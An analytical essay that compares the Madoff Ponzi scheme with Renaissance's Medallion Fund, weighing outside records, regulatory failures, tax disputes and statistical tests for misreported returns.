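A broker can print any statement it likes for its customers, but a real trade also creates records elsewhere. Suppose a dealer buys 100,000 Oracle shares from another broker. The dealer reports the trade to the NASD, the brokers' regulator, now called FINRA. The National Securities Clearing Corporation then sets each broker's purchases against its sales to work out what it owes. Three business days after the trade, the Depository Trust Company moves the shares from the seller's account to the buyer's. Trades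 in exchange-listed options go through the Options Clearing Corporation. All of these organizations keep outside records, meaning evidence that the organization under examination neither keeps nor controls.

A dealer can avoid some of this by matching one customer's purchase with another's sale on its own books, but the customers' shares must still be held somewhere. Madoff's firm held its customers' securities itself instead of using an independent custodian, so any shares it had bought for them in the United States should have been in its account at the depository.

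Records from inside the firm were much weaker evidence. Frank DiPascali, its former finance chief, testified at the trial of five colleagues that staff had produced a fake report while an auditor waited for it. According to Carrier Management (2013), he found his colleagues tossing the freshly printed pages around "like a medicine ball" to make them look worn. They then put the report in a refrigerator because it was still hot from the printer.

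### Comparing the customers' papers with the outside records

After Madoff confessed, H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, hired specialists from FTI Consulting to find out what a request for outside records would have revealed. *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, Report 468, 2009) presents their findings. The specialists began with customer papers that Madoff's firm had given to SEC examiners in 2005, so the examiners could have made the same comparisons with outside records.

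The first test used statements for two funds run by Kingate, a feeder fund manager, and covered the four trading days from March 10 to March 15, 2005. The statements listed trades in 44 stocks. FTI's team checked all six NASDAQ stocks and eight picked at random from the 38 on the New York Stock Exchange. For each of the 14 stocks on each day, the volume on Kingate's statements was two to 12 times what Madoff's firm had reported to the NASD for its entire business. On March 14, the statements showed purchases and sales of 1,643,600 Oracle shares, while the firm had reported about 136,850.

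If Kingate's statements had been accurate, the firm's total volume should have been larger than Kingate's. The total also included trades by Madoff's market makers, and Kingate was only one of the roughly 15 clients Madoff eventually admitted to having. The NASD data missed some trades, such as those made on certain electronic networks, so the team repeated the comparison with the more complete clearing records. Kingate's supposed volume was again far too high.

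The clearest evidence came from the depository's records. According to trade confirmations, Fairfield Sentry owned 35,682,300 shares of 14 companies on January 26, 2005. The depository's records for that day showed 90,200 shares of those companies in Madoff's account, about one for every 400 on the confirmations. Most of those 90,200 shares probably belonged to his market-making business.

Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and neither the NASD nor the clearing records would show those trades. FTI's team thought this explanation was unlikely. London opened at 4 a.m. New York time and the NASDAQ system accepted trade reports from 8 a.m., so Madoff would have had four hours to trade several hundred thousand shares of each company in a market with few buyers and sellers. Still, the examiners would have needed help from European regulators and banks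 to rule out European trading.

Treasury bills, which on some days were supposed to make up Fairfield's entire portfolio, were harder to trace because many American and foreign institutions can hold them. FTI's team did not have enough data to verify the options either, but Madoff's firm belonged to the Options Clearing Corporation, so the SEC could have asked the corporation about them.

The examiners could see one problem with the options without outside records. Madoff had told the New York team that he stopped using options in his strategy after January 2004. But the confirmations his firm sent to Fairfield in 2005 showed trades in S&P 100 options, so he was either lying to the SEC or sending false confirmations to his largest feeder fund.

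According to the inspector general's report, only the SEC, the NASD, NASDAQ and the depository's parent company had access to the trade and clearing data needed for the full comparison. Feeder funds, their advisers and their auditors had no right to see it. Markopolos and Renaissance could show that the trades were implausible, but they had to rely on the SEC to find out whether the trades existed.

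### Three examinations and two investigations

Kotz (2009) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008. The agency conducted three examinations and two investigations of his investment business but did not verify his trading with an independent party in any of them, although its staff came close several times.

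| SEC inquiry | Outside evidence it sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records of the Depository Trust Company | The staff got them from Madoff |
| 2004 examination, Washington | Trading data from the NASD | The staff drafted a letter and never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | Feeder funds' trades from Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his trades | Barclays reported no activity in the account, and nobody pursued the reply |
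| 2006 investigation, New York | Madoff's options positions from the NASD | The reply showed none on the date in question, and the staff took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation, New York | Documents from European trading partners | The staff drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

In 1992, the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, because the associate was offering "100%" safe investments with steady, high returns. The SEC learned that all the money was with Madoff, made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, and took the matter no further. Kotz faults the staff for not considering that Madoff might have repaid those customers with other clients' money, as the operator of a Ponzi scheme would.

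In its 2004 and 2005 examinations, the SEC looked mainly for front-running. The Washington examination stemmed from a complaint by a respected hedge fund manager, who asked whether the options market was big enough for Madoff's trades, why nobody independent held the assets and whether the auditor was a relative. The manager did not mention front-running. According to Report 468, the group in charge chose that focus because front-running was its area of expertise. Neither team included any of the SEC's specialists in investment advisers, who would have known to verify the returns and the custody of the assets.

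The Washington staff decided not to send the letter to the NASD because the data would have taken too long to review. Their managers then moved them to a project on mutual funds, and they never returned to Madoff. The New York examination was prompted by Renaissance's e-mails but started eight months after the SEC found them, partly because the office was waiting for an examiner who understood options. Yet the team did not examine the options after Madoff said he no longer used them, and it never contacted Renaissance. For a time, neither office knew about the other's examination, and the New York team learned of Washington's from Madoff.

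Both teams caught him in contradictions. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". Both discovered that his little-known investment business made much more money than his famous market-making firm, and neither saw this as a reason for concern. When they found an inconsistency, the examiners usually asked Madoff about it and accepted his answer.

Barclays replied that Madoff's account was recently opened and had no recent transactions, but that he had a trading relationship with a British affiliate of the bank. This did not rule out that he was trading legitimately through the affiliate. The obvious next step was to write to the affiliate, but nobody did. The examiners testified that their assistant director had not shown them the reply. The NASD's answer about the options was also inconclusive, because it matched what Madoff had told the examiners but contradicted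 his investors' paperwork.

The New York examiners also wanted to visit the feeder funds. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. Heavy withdrawals would have exposed a Ponzi scheme, but would have been only a nuisance to an honest manager of large, easily sold stocks. The examiners closed the examination without explaining the returns. One of them suspected that Madoff was timing the market with information about European orders, although nobody had analyzed the idea.

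The SEC had the least excuse for missing the fraud in its last investigation, because Markopolos had told it in writing that a Ponzi scheme was highly likely. The staff doubted him almost at once, and one investigator wrote of having "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). The staff spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

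Madoff testified in May 2006 and gave the SEC his account number at the depository. He assumed someone would call to check it, and later said he had thought it was "the end game, over". He was astonished when nobody called. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reproduces this account from the inspector general's summary.

Kotz looked for corruption behind the many failures and found none. An SEC official who had been involved in the examinations later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz concluded that the relationship had not influenced them. He put more weight on inexperience and on Madoff's standing. The Washington Times (2009) quotes him as telling the senators that "a lot of people just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme".

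Kotz is more confident than his consultants about what a proper check would have achieved. He told the Senate that the staff would have uncovered the fraud if they had followed through on any of their later attempts to obtain outside evidence. Report 468 says that the trading data would have raised a serious red flag, and that further inquiry would likely have led to the scheme. The more cautious view is easier to defend for the trading data, because Madoff could still have claimed that he traded in Europe, and FTI's team knew in 2009 what it was looking for. Kotz's view is easier to defend for the depository, because even an examiner who didn't suspect a Ponzi scheme would have had to ask where 35 million shares were.

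### How the inspections reassured investors

Each inquiry that ended without an accusation made Madoff look safer. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant potential investors about the SEC's examinations, and that the absence of any finding encouraged more people to invest. Staff on the later inquiries also knew how the earlier ones had ended. Simona Suh, an attorney on the 2006 investigation, knew that two examinations had already looked at the same allegations without referring the case to her division, according to her testimony in the SEC's exhibits.

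Investors mistakenly treated the SEC's failure to find wrongdoing as evidence that Madoff's trades existed, which the SEC had not checked. The value of a clean inspection depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one explanation than under another. A search for front-running will find none if a manager makes no trades, and will probably find none if his profits are genuine. The ratio between those two explanations is therefore about one, so the result should not have changed anyone's opinion about which was true. A match between the customers' papers and the depository's records would have been real evidence for Madoff, because a Ponzi scheme could hardly have produced it.

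Few investors could have reasoned this way, since they did not know what the examiners had checked. The SEC had no reason to publish the scope of an examination, and Madoff would have benefited from making it sound as broad as possible. Lawyers are still arguing about how much a professional investor could infer from such an inspection. In litigation over Fairfield Sentry, Hirsch (2026) argues in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch* that a regulatory investigation and an investment manager's own inquiries have different tasks and goals. Madoff's case supports this, since a regulator looks for violations of particular rules, while an investor needs to know that the assets exist.

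### The auditor, Aksia and the bank

With no independent custodian, the auditor should have been the main outside check on whether the securities existed. For years, investors disagreed about who the auditor was. Renaissance had heard that it was Madoff's brother-in-law. Markopolos told the SEC about a London fund that had asked to send in accountants from one of the six largest firms. Madoff's side refused, citing secrecy, and said that only his brother could audit the performance. The fund invested more than $200 million anyway because it liked the steady returns.

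Madoff's auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, an accounting firm in the suburbs north of New York City. Aksia, a company that researches hedge funds for institutions, looked into the firm in 2007 and learned that its office measured 13 by 18 feet and that it had three people: a 78-year-old partner who lived in Florida, a secretary and one working accountant. Aksia advised its clients not to invest in Madoff's feeder funds, and described its reasons in a letter to them on the day Madoff was arrested. The accountant, David Friehling, pleaded guilty in 2009 to charges that included securities fraud. He denied knowing about the Ponzi scheme but admitted that he had not carried out proper audits.

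Aksia needed no special access to learn this. One working accountant could not have verified billions of dollars in securities, so the audit gave investors almost no assurance, though the firm's size alone did not prove fraud. The SEC could have gone further by asking Friehling whether he had ever confirmed that the securities existed. Two of the complaints had questioned the auditor's independence, and Report 468 found that neither examination team looked into it adequately.

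Kotz found that numerous private firms had decided not to invest with Madoff after basic inquiries, because of the same warning signs that the SEC had dismissed. *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* records that an executive of the Chicago Board Options Exchange told Markopolos in September 2006 that several traders of S&P 100 options also thought Madoff was a fraud. These traders would have been among the first to notice a customer as large as Madoff was supposed to be.

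Most of these firms had little to gain by raising the alarm. Madoff's bank, JPMorgan Chase, handled the billions that moved in and out of his accounts. In February 2006, one of its risk analysts reported that a feeder fund's returns made no sense because they were far better than those of the securities it supposedly held. Truthdig's *JPMorgan Chase Execs Doubted Madoff Before the Fall* reports, citing court papers, that the bank had cut its own investment in Madoff-linked funds from $276 million to $35 million by the time of his arrest, but kept his accounts open until that day.

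## How do we know that Medallion's profits were real, and which checks separated it from Madoff?

Medallion has never published audited accounts, so the case that its profits were real rests on indirect evidence: bank records that Senate investigators collected, Renaissance's statements to government agencies, the cash that left the fund and the taxes its owners paid. The most useful evidence comes from a tax dispute in which the firm and its critics agreed that the money existed but disagreed about almost everything else.

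### What the banks recorded

In 2014 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on basket options, contracts whose value depends on a chosen group of shares. Deutsche Bank and Barclays had sold them to Renaissance. According to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*, Medallion bought an option on a basket of thousands of shares instead of buying the shares themselves, and told the bank how to trade its contents. The hearing was about the tax advantages of this arrangement, but because of it, two large banks also had records of Medallion's trades.

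The subcommittee found that Renaissance had used the options to shelter about $34 billion of Medallion's income over more than a decade, according to Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes*. It also counted the trades, an average of 26 million to 39 million a year, as Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion's Returns* reports. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, published testimony that puts the number at more than 100,000 a day. A year has about 250 trading days, so 26 million trades come to 104,000 a day and the two counts agree. (They are not independent, because the witness worked from the subcommittee's material.)

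A bank that sells such an option owes the customer any gain on the basket. If Medallion's trades had been imaginary, Deutsche Bank and Barclays would have paid out billions of dollars of their own money, year after year, for gains that didn't exist. Madoff had no such counterparty, because he wrote his customers' statements himself.

The subcommittee had some reason to prefer a large figure, since larger profits meant a larger unpaid tax bill. Renaissance had the opposite interest, yet its executives defended how they had reported the profits and did not dispute their size. The main weakness of the bank evidence is that it covers only part of the fund's trading. The $34 billion is about a third of the $100 billion in trading gains that Zuckerman counts, and it leaves out the fund's early years and its trading in futures and currencies.

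Bank records show that trades made money, but not why. Medallion's hundred thousand small trades a day look much more like statistical forecasting than trading on inside information. A trader with tips about coming takeovers would make a few large bets and win most of them. Front-running can also involve many small trades, but it requires seeing other people's orders, and Renaissance was a fund manager without a brokerage like Madoff's.

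### What Renaissance told the Labor Department

Renaissance's employees wanted to put their retirement savings into Medallion. US law restricts dealings between a retirement account and the saver's employer, so the firm had to ask the Department of Labor for an exemption. Its application, which the Federal Register (2014) summarizes, gives Medallion's average return before fees as 71.88% a year from January 1994 to December 2013. The yearly figures Zuckerman published five years later average about 71% for the same period.

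Because the figures agree, we know that Renaissance gave the government much the same numbers as it gave its investors. The numbers could still have been false, and the Department noted that its summary relied on the firm's own representations. But lying to a federal agency is a crime, and Renaissance had little to gain from it because the application could not bring in outside money.

According to the same summary, a "nationally-recognized accounting firm", which it does not name, audits Medallion every year. The Department of Labor's *Proposed Exemptions From Certain Prohibited Transaction Restrictions* (2012) set further conditions for the retirement accounts:

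- Renaissance had to value shares at market prices from independent sources.
- Savers could withdraw cash at least once a quarter.
- Renaissance had to keep the relevant records for six years and open them to the Department, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the SEC and the futures regulator.

The condition on valuation was weaker, because where no market price was available, a committee of senior Renaissance employees who were themselves investors in the fund set the value. This matters little for a fund that trades mostly in liquid markets. A more important limitation is that these rules covered what inspectors could see, and nobody has published what any inspector did see. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor (*The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, 2020) that the SEC spent two years in Renaissance's offices after the Madoff scandal and found nothing "nefarious". That is mild reassurance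 at best, since the SEC had also cleared Madoff.

The application also shows that Medallion held about $10.3 billion in March 2013, and that almost all of the money at risk belonged to Renaissance, its owners and its staff. About 100 of the firm's 295 employees owned part of it. Renaissance had also created a separate fund as a "perk" for employees who were not wealthy enough to invest in Medallion directly.

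Employees have lost their savings in their employers' frauds, so a large insider stake may prove only that the insiders believed in the returns. At Renaissance that belief is stronger evidence than usual, because the investors included the people who wrote the trading programs, while Madoff's feeder funds had only his paperwork to go on.

### Where the money went

Whyte reports that Medallion has been closed to outside capital since 1993. From 2010 to 2018 it returned more than 29% a year after fees, yet its assets stayed at about $10 billion, so it must have paid out at least $2.9 billion in a typical year, or about $26 billion over the nine years. If the profits had been imaginary, these payments would have emptied the fund in less than four years, because no new investors were adding money.

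This is the opposite of how a Ponzi scheme works, but the calculation uses Renaissance's own figures for returns and assets. Outside estimates of the assets differ a little. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* says Medallion never held more than $10 billion, slightly below the figure in the Labor Department's notice, and Fox Business gives about $15 billion for 2021. Even the highest figure is tiny compared with what the fund would have held if its owners had left their profits in it.

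The 2021 tax settlement, in which the owners agreed to pay as much as $7 billion personally, is better evidence that they received real money. Paying tax on a profit does not prove that the profit exists, since Madoff's clients unknowingly paid tax for years on gains he had invented. But Simons, Mercer and Brown would have known if Medallion's gains were false, and they had spent years resisting the bill.

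### How a tiny edge can yield a steady profit

The evidence so far suggests that Medallion made money, but doesn't explain how it could do so almost every month. Mercer's remark about being right 50.75% of the time offers a partial explanation. Physics World and Whyte both take the figure from Zuckerman's book, and no document confirms it. Mercer also did not say which years it covered or whether winning trades were as large as losing ones, so the figure is best treated as an illustration.

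Suppose a bet wins or loses one unit and wins 50.75% of the time. The average gain is 0.5075 − 0.4925, or 0.015 units, and the standard deviation is almost exactly one unit. If someone makes N such bets and none affects another, the average total gain grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root:

Average gain ÷ standard deviation = 0.015 × N ÷ √N = 0.015 × √N

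| Independent bets | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 | about 40% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | about 7% |
| 250,000 | 3,750 | 500 | 7.5 | less than one in a trillion |

A casino makes money in the same way. Its edge on each spin of a roulette wheel is small, but over enough spins it is nearly certain to make a profit.

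The formula greatly overstates Medallion's consistency if every trade counts as a separate bet. With 26 million trades a year, the ratio would be about 76, and the fund would never have had a losing day. It had three losing months in its second decade, or one in 40. If monthly returns follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a monthly ratio of about 2, which requires around 17,000 independent bets a month. The Senate's count comes to more than two million trades a month, so on these assumptions it took well over 100 trades to make one independent bet.

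There are ordinary reasons for this. A computer may split one order into dozens of small trades, and different positions may depend on the same pattern in prices. Even very weak links between bets do great damage. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the ratio becomes:

0.015 × √N ÷ √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0.0001 between bets reduces the ratio for 250,000 bets from 7.5 to about 1.5, and adding more bets cannot raise it above 1.5. A manager with a small edge therefore gains more from finding unrelated bets than from making more of the same ones.

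Trading costs are just as dangerous. Suppose one unit is 1% of the price of a $50 share, or 50 cents. The average gain is then three-quarters of a cent a share. If trading costs half a cent a share, the ratio for 250,000 bets falls from 7.5 to 2.5. If it costs a full cent, the strategy loses money. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that Medallion's execution must be "stellar", though he inferred this from its results.

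Trading costs rise with size, because a large buyer pushes up the price before finishing the purchase. The problem is worst for short-term strategies. The Economist notes that market inefficiencies are larger over short periods but can absorb less money. A fund that doubled the size of its bets would therefore earn less per dollar, which is a good reason to turn investors away.

Borrowing helps explain how Medallion could gain 66% a year. Brown told the Senate subcommittee that "on an unlevered basis, our models produce modest returns with very low volatility." Renaissance borrowed to enlarge those returns, and the subcommittee found that it could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested. A fund that always borrowed this much would hold $18 of positions for each dollar of its own, and could gain 66% if the positions earned 3.7% a year more than the cost of borrowing. A 5.6% fall in the positions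 would wipe out its investors, so only a fund with very steady returns could risk borrowing so much.

The method Renaissance described could therefore have produced Medallion's results, while the one Madoff described could not have produced his. But anyone can describe such a method, and the arithmetic does not show that Renaissance had found enough patterns to bet on.

### Cornell's puzzle

In the December 2019 paper *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, Cornell uses the fund to challenge the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market without taking more risk. Cornell compared the fund with the stock market, which would have turned $100 into $1,910 over the same 31 years, and ran a regression to see whether known risk factors explained the returns. Cornell concludes that there is "no adequate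 rational market explanation for this performance".

This is narrower than an accusation of fraud. Cornell looked for a risk that Medallion's investors were being paid to bear and did not find one. The paper's comparison with an investor who times the market perfectly is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that investor chooses between stocks and Treasury bills once a month and never borrows. Medallion made thousands of bets at a time and borrowed heavily, so the return from perfect monthly timing does not limit what it could earn.

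Some of the people who had helped Cornell with the paper were less puzzled. Kenneth French of Dartmouth College, whose work with Eugene Fama did much to identify those risk factors, told Whyte, "It appears that they're just better than the rest of us." Harvey attributed the fund's success to low trading costs, employees who rarely leave with its secrets and a refusal to take too much money. Zuckerman added cheap borrowing. These reasons plausibly explain why an edge would last and pay so well, but not where it comes from. Harvey expected competitors to work that out eventually.

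Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, objected to the question itself. In Calvello's view, Cornell assumed that investing is a human activity and that human reason must be able to explain its results. Calvello argued that investors should be ready to accept results they can't understand, because AI systems that learn without human data or expertise have produced superhuman results in other fields.

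Calvello is right that an expert may be astonished because the expert's theory is limited. But the essay contains no evidence about Medallion's returns, and the fund is a poor example of knowledge without people. The Economist reports that Medallion's share trading struggled for months until a young programmer found that Mercer had typed a fixed value for the S&P 500 into one of half a million lines of code. Madoff's investors could also have used Calvello's argument to dismiss Markopolos, by telling him that he failed to understand a new kind of trading.

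### Why did the outside funds lose money in 2020?

Renaissance also manages three funds for outsiders. In 2020, the Institutional Equities Fund lost 19%, and the other two lost 32% and 31%, according to investor letters described in BNN Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*. Medallion gained 76% that year, according to one of its investors, cited in Institutional Investor's *Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. Cornell had already asked in April how the funds for outsiders could be down so much if the firm had "such secret sauce".

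The gap was sometimes narrower. In 2016 the Institutional Equities Fund gained 21.5% after fees, while Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives Medallion's gain as 25%. The 25% figure is probably too low, since the figures Whyte used are above 29% for every year from 2010 to 2018. Some comparisons also exaggerate the gap because they use Medallion's return before fees and the other funds' returns after fees.

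According to FA Magazine, Renaissance explained that the outside funds had too little protection against falling prices during the crash of March 2020 and too much during the recovery. This is plausible because the funds trade differently. Medallion trades in many markets and holds its positions briefly. The Institutional Equities Fund buys only shares and holds them for long periods, so its models had little time to adjust in a crash that lasted weeks. It also aims to beat the S&P 500 by only four to six percentage points a year before fees.

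Renaissance always told clients that its public funds used a different strategy from Medallion's, but many had apparently hoped for more. Nick Patterson, a former executive, said that many people believed the strategies were different only after the results of 2020, according to Business Insider. The three public funds recovered by 20%, 15% and 10% in 2021.

SWFI's *Could Jim Simons' Renaissance Technologies Face an SEC Investigation?* anticipated a more hostile reading, that insiders kept the better algorithm for themselves. In a sense they did. If Medallion's strategy has room for only about $10 billion, Renaissance had to exclude someone, and it chose to exclude its customers. That raises a fair question about where its best researchers spend their time, but it is not evidence of false returns.

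A far worse possibility is that Medallion took its profits from Renaissance's client funds, for example by trading against them. Zuckerman had seen no evidence of this, and the amounts make it an unlikely source of most of the money. At its average return, Medallion's $10.3 billion would have earned about $7.4 billion a year before fees. The client funds held $11.3 billion in March 2013, so to supply that much they would have had to lose about two-thirds of their assets every year. Smaller transfers would be harder to rule out.

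The bad year is, if anything, weak evidence that Renaissance reported honestly. A firm inventing its results would have had a strong reason to show gains to clients who could withdraw their money. Renaissance instead reported heavy losses to those clients and large gains in a fund that outsiders could not buy. Clients withdrew a net $1.85 billion in December 2020 alone and asked for another $1.9 billion in January. Renaissance survived these withdrawals, whereas Madoff's operation collapsed when his clients asked for their money in 2008.

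### Basket options and the tax settlement

Real profits can still come with improper conduct, and the options that help verify Medallion's profits were also the subject of its most serious legal dispute. The United States taxes gains on assets held for more than a year at a lower rate than short-term gains. For much of the disputed period, the top rate was 15% on long-term gains and 35% on short-term gains. Medallion often held shares for days or even seconds, so its gains would normally have been short-term.

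A basket option turned short-term trading gains into a long-term gain on paper. Suppose the bank traded the shares in a basket thousands of times over 13 months, at Renaissance's direction, and made $100 million. If Medallion had owned the shares, its investors would have owed about $35 million in tax. Because Medallion owned only the option, and had held it for more than a year, its investors reported a single long-term gain and owed about $15 million. A saving of 20 percentage points on $34 billion comes to $6.8 billion, the amount the Senate investigators estimated.

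Renaissance's executives told the Senate that the firm had entered into the deals for reasons other than tax and had complied with the law. Its legal advisers had approved the arrangement. Medallion did need to borrow, because its models made modest returns without leverage, and the options provided a lot of it. An option also limits the buyer's loss to the price paid, which is valuable to anyone who has borrowed $17 for each dollar of their own.

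These reasons explain why Renaissance wanted the banks' money and protection, but they don't justify treating the profits as long-term gains. Renaissance chose the trades in the basket and received the profits, much as an owner of the shares would have. The IRS argued that the gains were therefore short-term. A former aide to Carl Levin, the senator who led the hearing, called the arrangement an "outrageous tax scam".

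The two sides settled in September 2021. Simons and six other current or former board members, including Brown and Mercer, agreed to pay all the additional tax that would have been due on short-term gains, with interest and penalties. Medallion's other investors would pay 80% of the additional tax, with interest but no penalties. Simons paid a further $670 million over a related dividend tax problem. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Fox Business, put the total at up to $7 billion for the years 2005 to 2015 and called it possibly the largest tax settlement in history.

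Brown wrote to investors that Renaissance had "vigorously advocated the correctness of Medallion's tax reporting" through several years of appeals. He wrote that the board settled because litigation might have led to "harsher terms and penalties", according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Execs Will Pay $7 Billion*. As a result, no court ruled on the tax treatment. But the board members gave up the entire tax advantage and paid penalties, which suggests that they did not expect to do well in court.

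The settlement doesn't change Medallion's published returns, because they are calculated before the investors' personal taxes. But for years, part of what those investors kept was money that the IRS believed they owed to the government. An investigator who checked only whether the profits were real would have found no problem with Medallion and missed the tax dispute.

### The checks side by side

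| Check | Madoff | Medallion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between method and result | The stated strategy could not give such smooth returns | Many small bets and heavy borrowing could give such returns, but the models are secret | Suggestive |
| Trades in outside records | The depository held about one share for every 400 on Fairfield Sentry's confirmations | Two banks handled millions of trades a year and about $34 billion of profit | Decisive |
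| Who held the assets | Madoff's own firm | The banks, for trades through basket options | Decisive once someone asks the holder |
| Auditor | A firm with one working accountant | A nationally recognized firm, not named | Suggestive |
| Fees | Madoff took commissions and gave up incentive fees | 5% of assets and up to 44% of profits | Suggestive |
| Need for new money | Constant | None from outsiders since 1993, and large payments to owners | Nearly decisive if someone can verify the payments |
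| Admitted capacity limits | Claimed to be closed but kept accepting deposits | Held near $10 billion for years | Suggestive |

Only the outside records could show whether the trades existed. The flow of money is nearly as good a check, because a fund whose withdrawals exceed its deposits for decades can't be paying them from new deposits alone. But an outsider has to know that the payments were made, and Madoff's clients also received their withdrawals in full until 2008.

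Fees are harder to interpret. Hedge funds commonly charge 1% of assets and 20% of profits. On those terms, a manager with $7 billion who really earned 15% would collect about $280 million a year. Madoff let the feeder funds collect those fees instead, which gave them a strong reason to keep bringing him deposits. But a legitimate manager might also accept lower fees to attract clients.

Medallion's high fees would be better evidence that its manager knew what the fund was worth if outside clients had gone on paying them. At the top rates in the table, the fees would take about half of a 66% gain. But most of the people paying them worked for the firm and many owned part of it, so the fees largely moved money from employees to owners, who were often the same people. The retirement accounts paid no fees.

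The auditor's name and a limit on the fund's size are also easy to overrate. Large accounting firms have approved false accounts, and a fraudster can claim to be closed to new investors in order to seem exclusive, as Madoff did. Medallion's limit is more convincing because its owners gave up the fees they could have earned on billions of dollars of outsiders' money.

Ordinary investors could not see the decisive evidence in either case. Even the Senate obtained Medallion's trading figures only through a tax inquiry, more than 25 years after the fund opened. An investor in 2005 would have had to rely mostly on the suggestive checks, several of which pointed to the right conclusion.

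Secrecy would not have helped that investor tell the two funds apart, because both managers refused to explain how they made money. Madoff had to hide that there were no trades, and Renaissance had to stop competitors from copying its models, which would have destroyed its profits. Renaissance has gone to court to protect those models. A real edge and a fraud both give a manager good reason to be secretive, so secrecy has a likelihood ratio close to one.

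## Could a test of the returns alone have told the two apart?

Few investors in either fund could look at custody or bank records, but Madoff's clients received a return figure every month. Economists have designed tests that search monthly returns for signs of manipulation. The tests are easy to run, and several of them flag Madoff's returns as suspicious. They also flag many funds that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, and the limited evidence on Medallion suggests that some would have flagged it too.

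### Returns that are too smooth

A fund's returns show serial correlation if good months tend to follow good months and bad months tend to follow bad ones. This should be rare in heavily traded markets, because traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. Serial correlation may therefore mean that a manager is spreading each gain or loss over several months. Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov published an influential model of this in 2004, in which the reported return is a weighted average of recent true returns:

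Reported return = θ₀ × this month's return + θ₁ × last month's return + θ₂ × the return two months ago

The weights add up to 1, so every gain and loss eventually reaches the investors' statements. Suppose a manager reports half of each month's return at once and the other half a month later. If the fund's true returns over four months are 2%, 2%, −4% and 2%, the manager reports 2%, −1% and −1% for the last three. The long-run average stays the same. But if the true returns are unrelated from month to month, the standard deviation of the reported returns is 29% lower, the Sharpe ratio is 41% higher, and reported returns in neighboring months have a correlation of 0.5.

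Honest managers produce the same pattern when they own assets that rarely trade, such as private loans. They have to estimate the prices, and the estimates lag behind the market. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov thought thinly traded assets were the most likely reason for most of the serial correlation they found in hedge fund returns.

Bollen and Pool (2008), in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry*, looked for funds that delayed reporting losses but not gains. This pattern is harder to excuse because stale prices delay both, while a manager who fears withdrawals has a reason to delay only losses. They found that serial correlation that depends on whether a fund is gaining or losing was related to the size and volatility of the fund's investor flows, and was a leading indicator of fraud.

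These tests are suited to catching managers who disguise real returns. Madoff had no real returns and could make up each month's figure from scratch, so his record did not need to contain any serial correlation.

### Too few losses

In a large collection of honest returns, gains of 0.1% should be about as common as losses of 0.1%. Bollen and Pool's *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009) found that small gains were far more common than small losses. The data contained more than 215,000 monthly hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2005, according to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008).

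Fees could explain part of the gap. If a manager takes 20% of gains and no share of losses, gains of 0% to 1% before fees become gains of 0% to 0.8% after fees. The same number of months then falls within a range four-fifths as wide, so small gains become 25% more common even when returns are reported honestly.

Two other findings are more incriminating. The gap vanishes in the three months before an audit, even though managers charge fees in those months too. It also vanishes when returns are measured over two months at a time. This suggests that some managers reported a small loss as a gain and had to subtract the difference from the next month's return.

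These results show that some managers misreported, but they can't identify which ones. Adil Abdulali, a hedge fund risk manager, devised a version for single funds called the bias ratio:

Bias ratio = months with a gain of up to one standard deviation ÷ (1 + months with a loss of up to one standard deviation)

Riskdata, which sells software that calculates the ratio, published the results for Madoff two months after his arrest. From August 2005, Fairfield Sentry's bias ratio was between 6 and 7, while most of the 2,281 funds in its category scored between 1 and 3. Two earlier frauds, Bayou and Beacon Hill, scored 6 and 7. In the category, 20 funds looked suspicious, and six of those were Madoff's fund and its feeders. A Sharpe ratio cutoff that caught the same six funds flagged 78 out of 1,952.

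This result is weaker than it looks. All six funds were reporting returns that one man had made up, so the test caught only one fraud, and Riskdata did not establish whether the other 14 funds were honest. Abdulali was also one of the report's three authors, and they already knew about the fraud when they ran the test.

A simple count of Madoff's losing months is surprisingly weak evidence. In *The Rat Without a Tail*, Forray (2009) found only 14 losing months between December 1990 and April 2007, none with a loss of more than 1%. Over that period, Fairfield Sentry reported an average gain of 0.90% a month, with a monthly standard deviation of about 0.7%. If returns followed a bell curve with those values, about 20 of the 197 months would be losses, and the chance of 14 or fewer would be about 9%. An investor who accepted the average and the standard deviation therefore had little reason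 to be surprised by the number of losses. The standard deviation was strangely low, but an investor could see that only by comparing it with the market or with the stated strategy.

### A score that resists gaming

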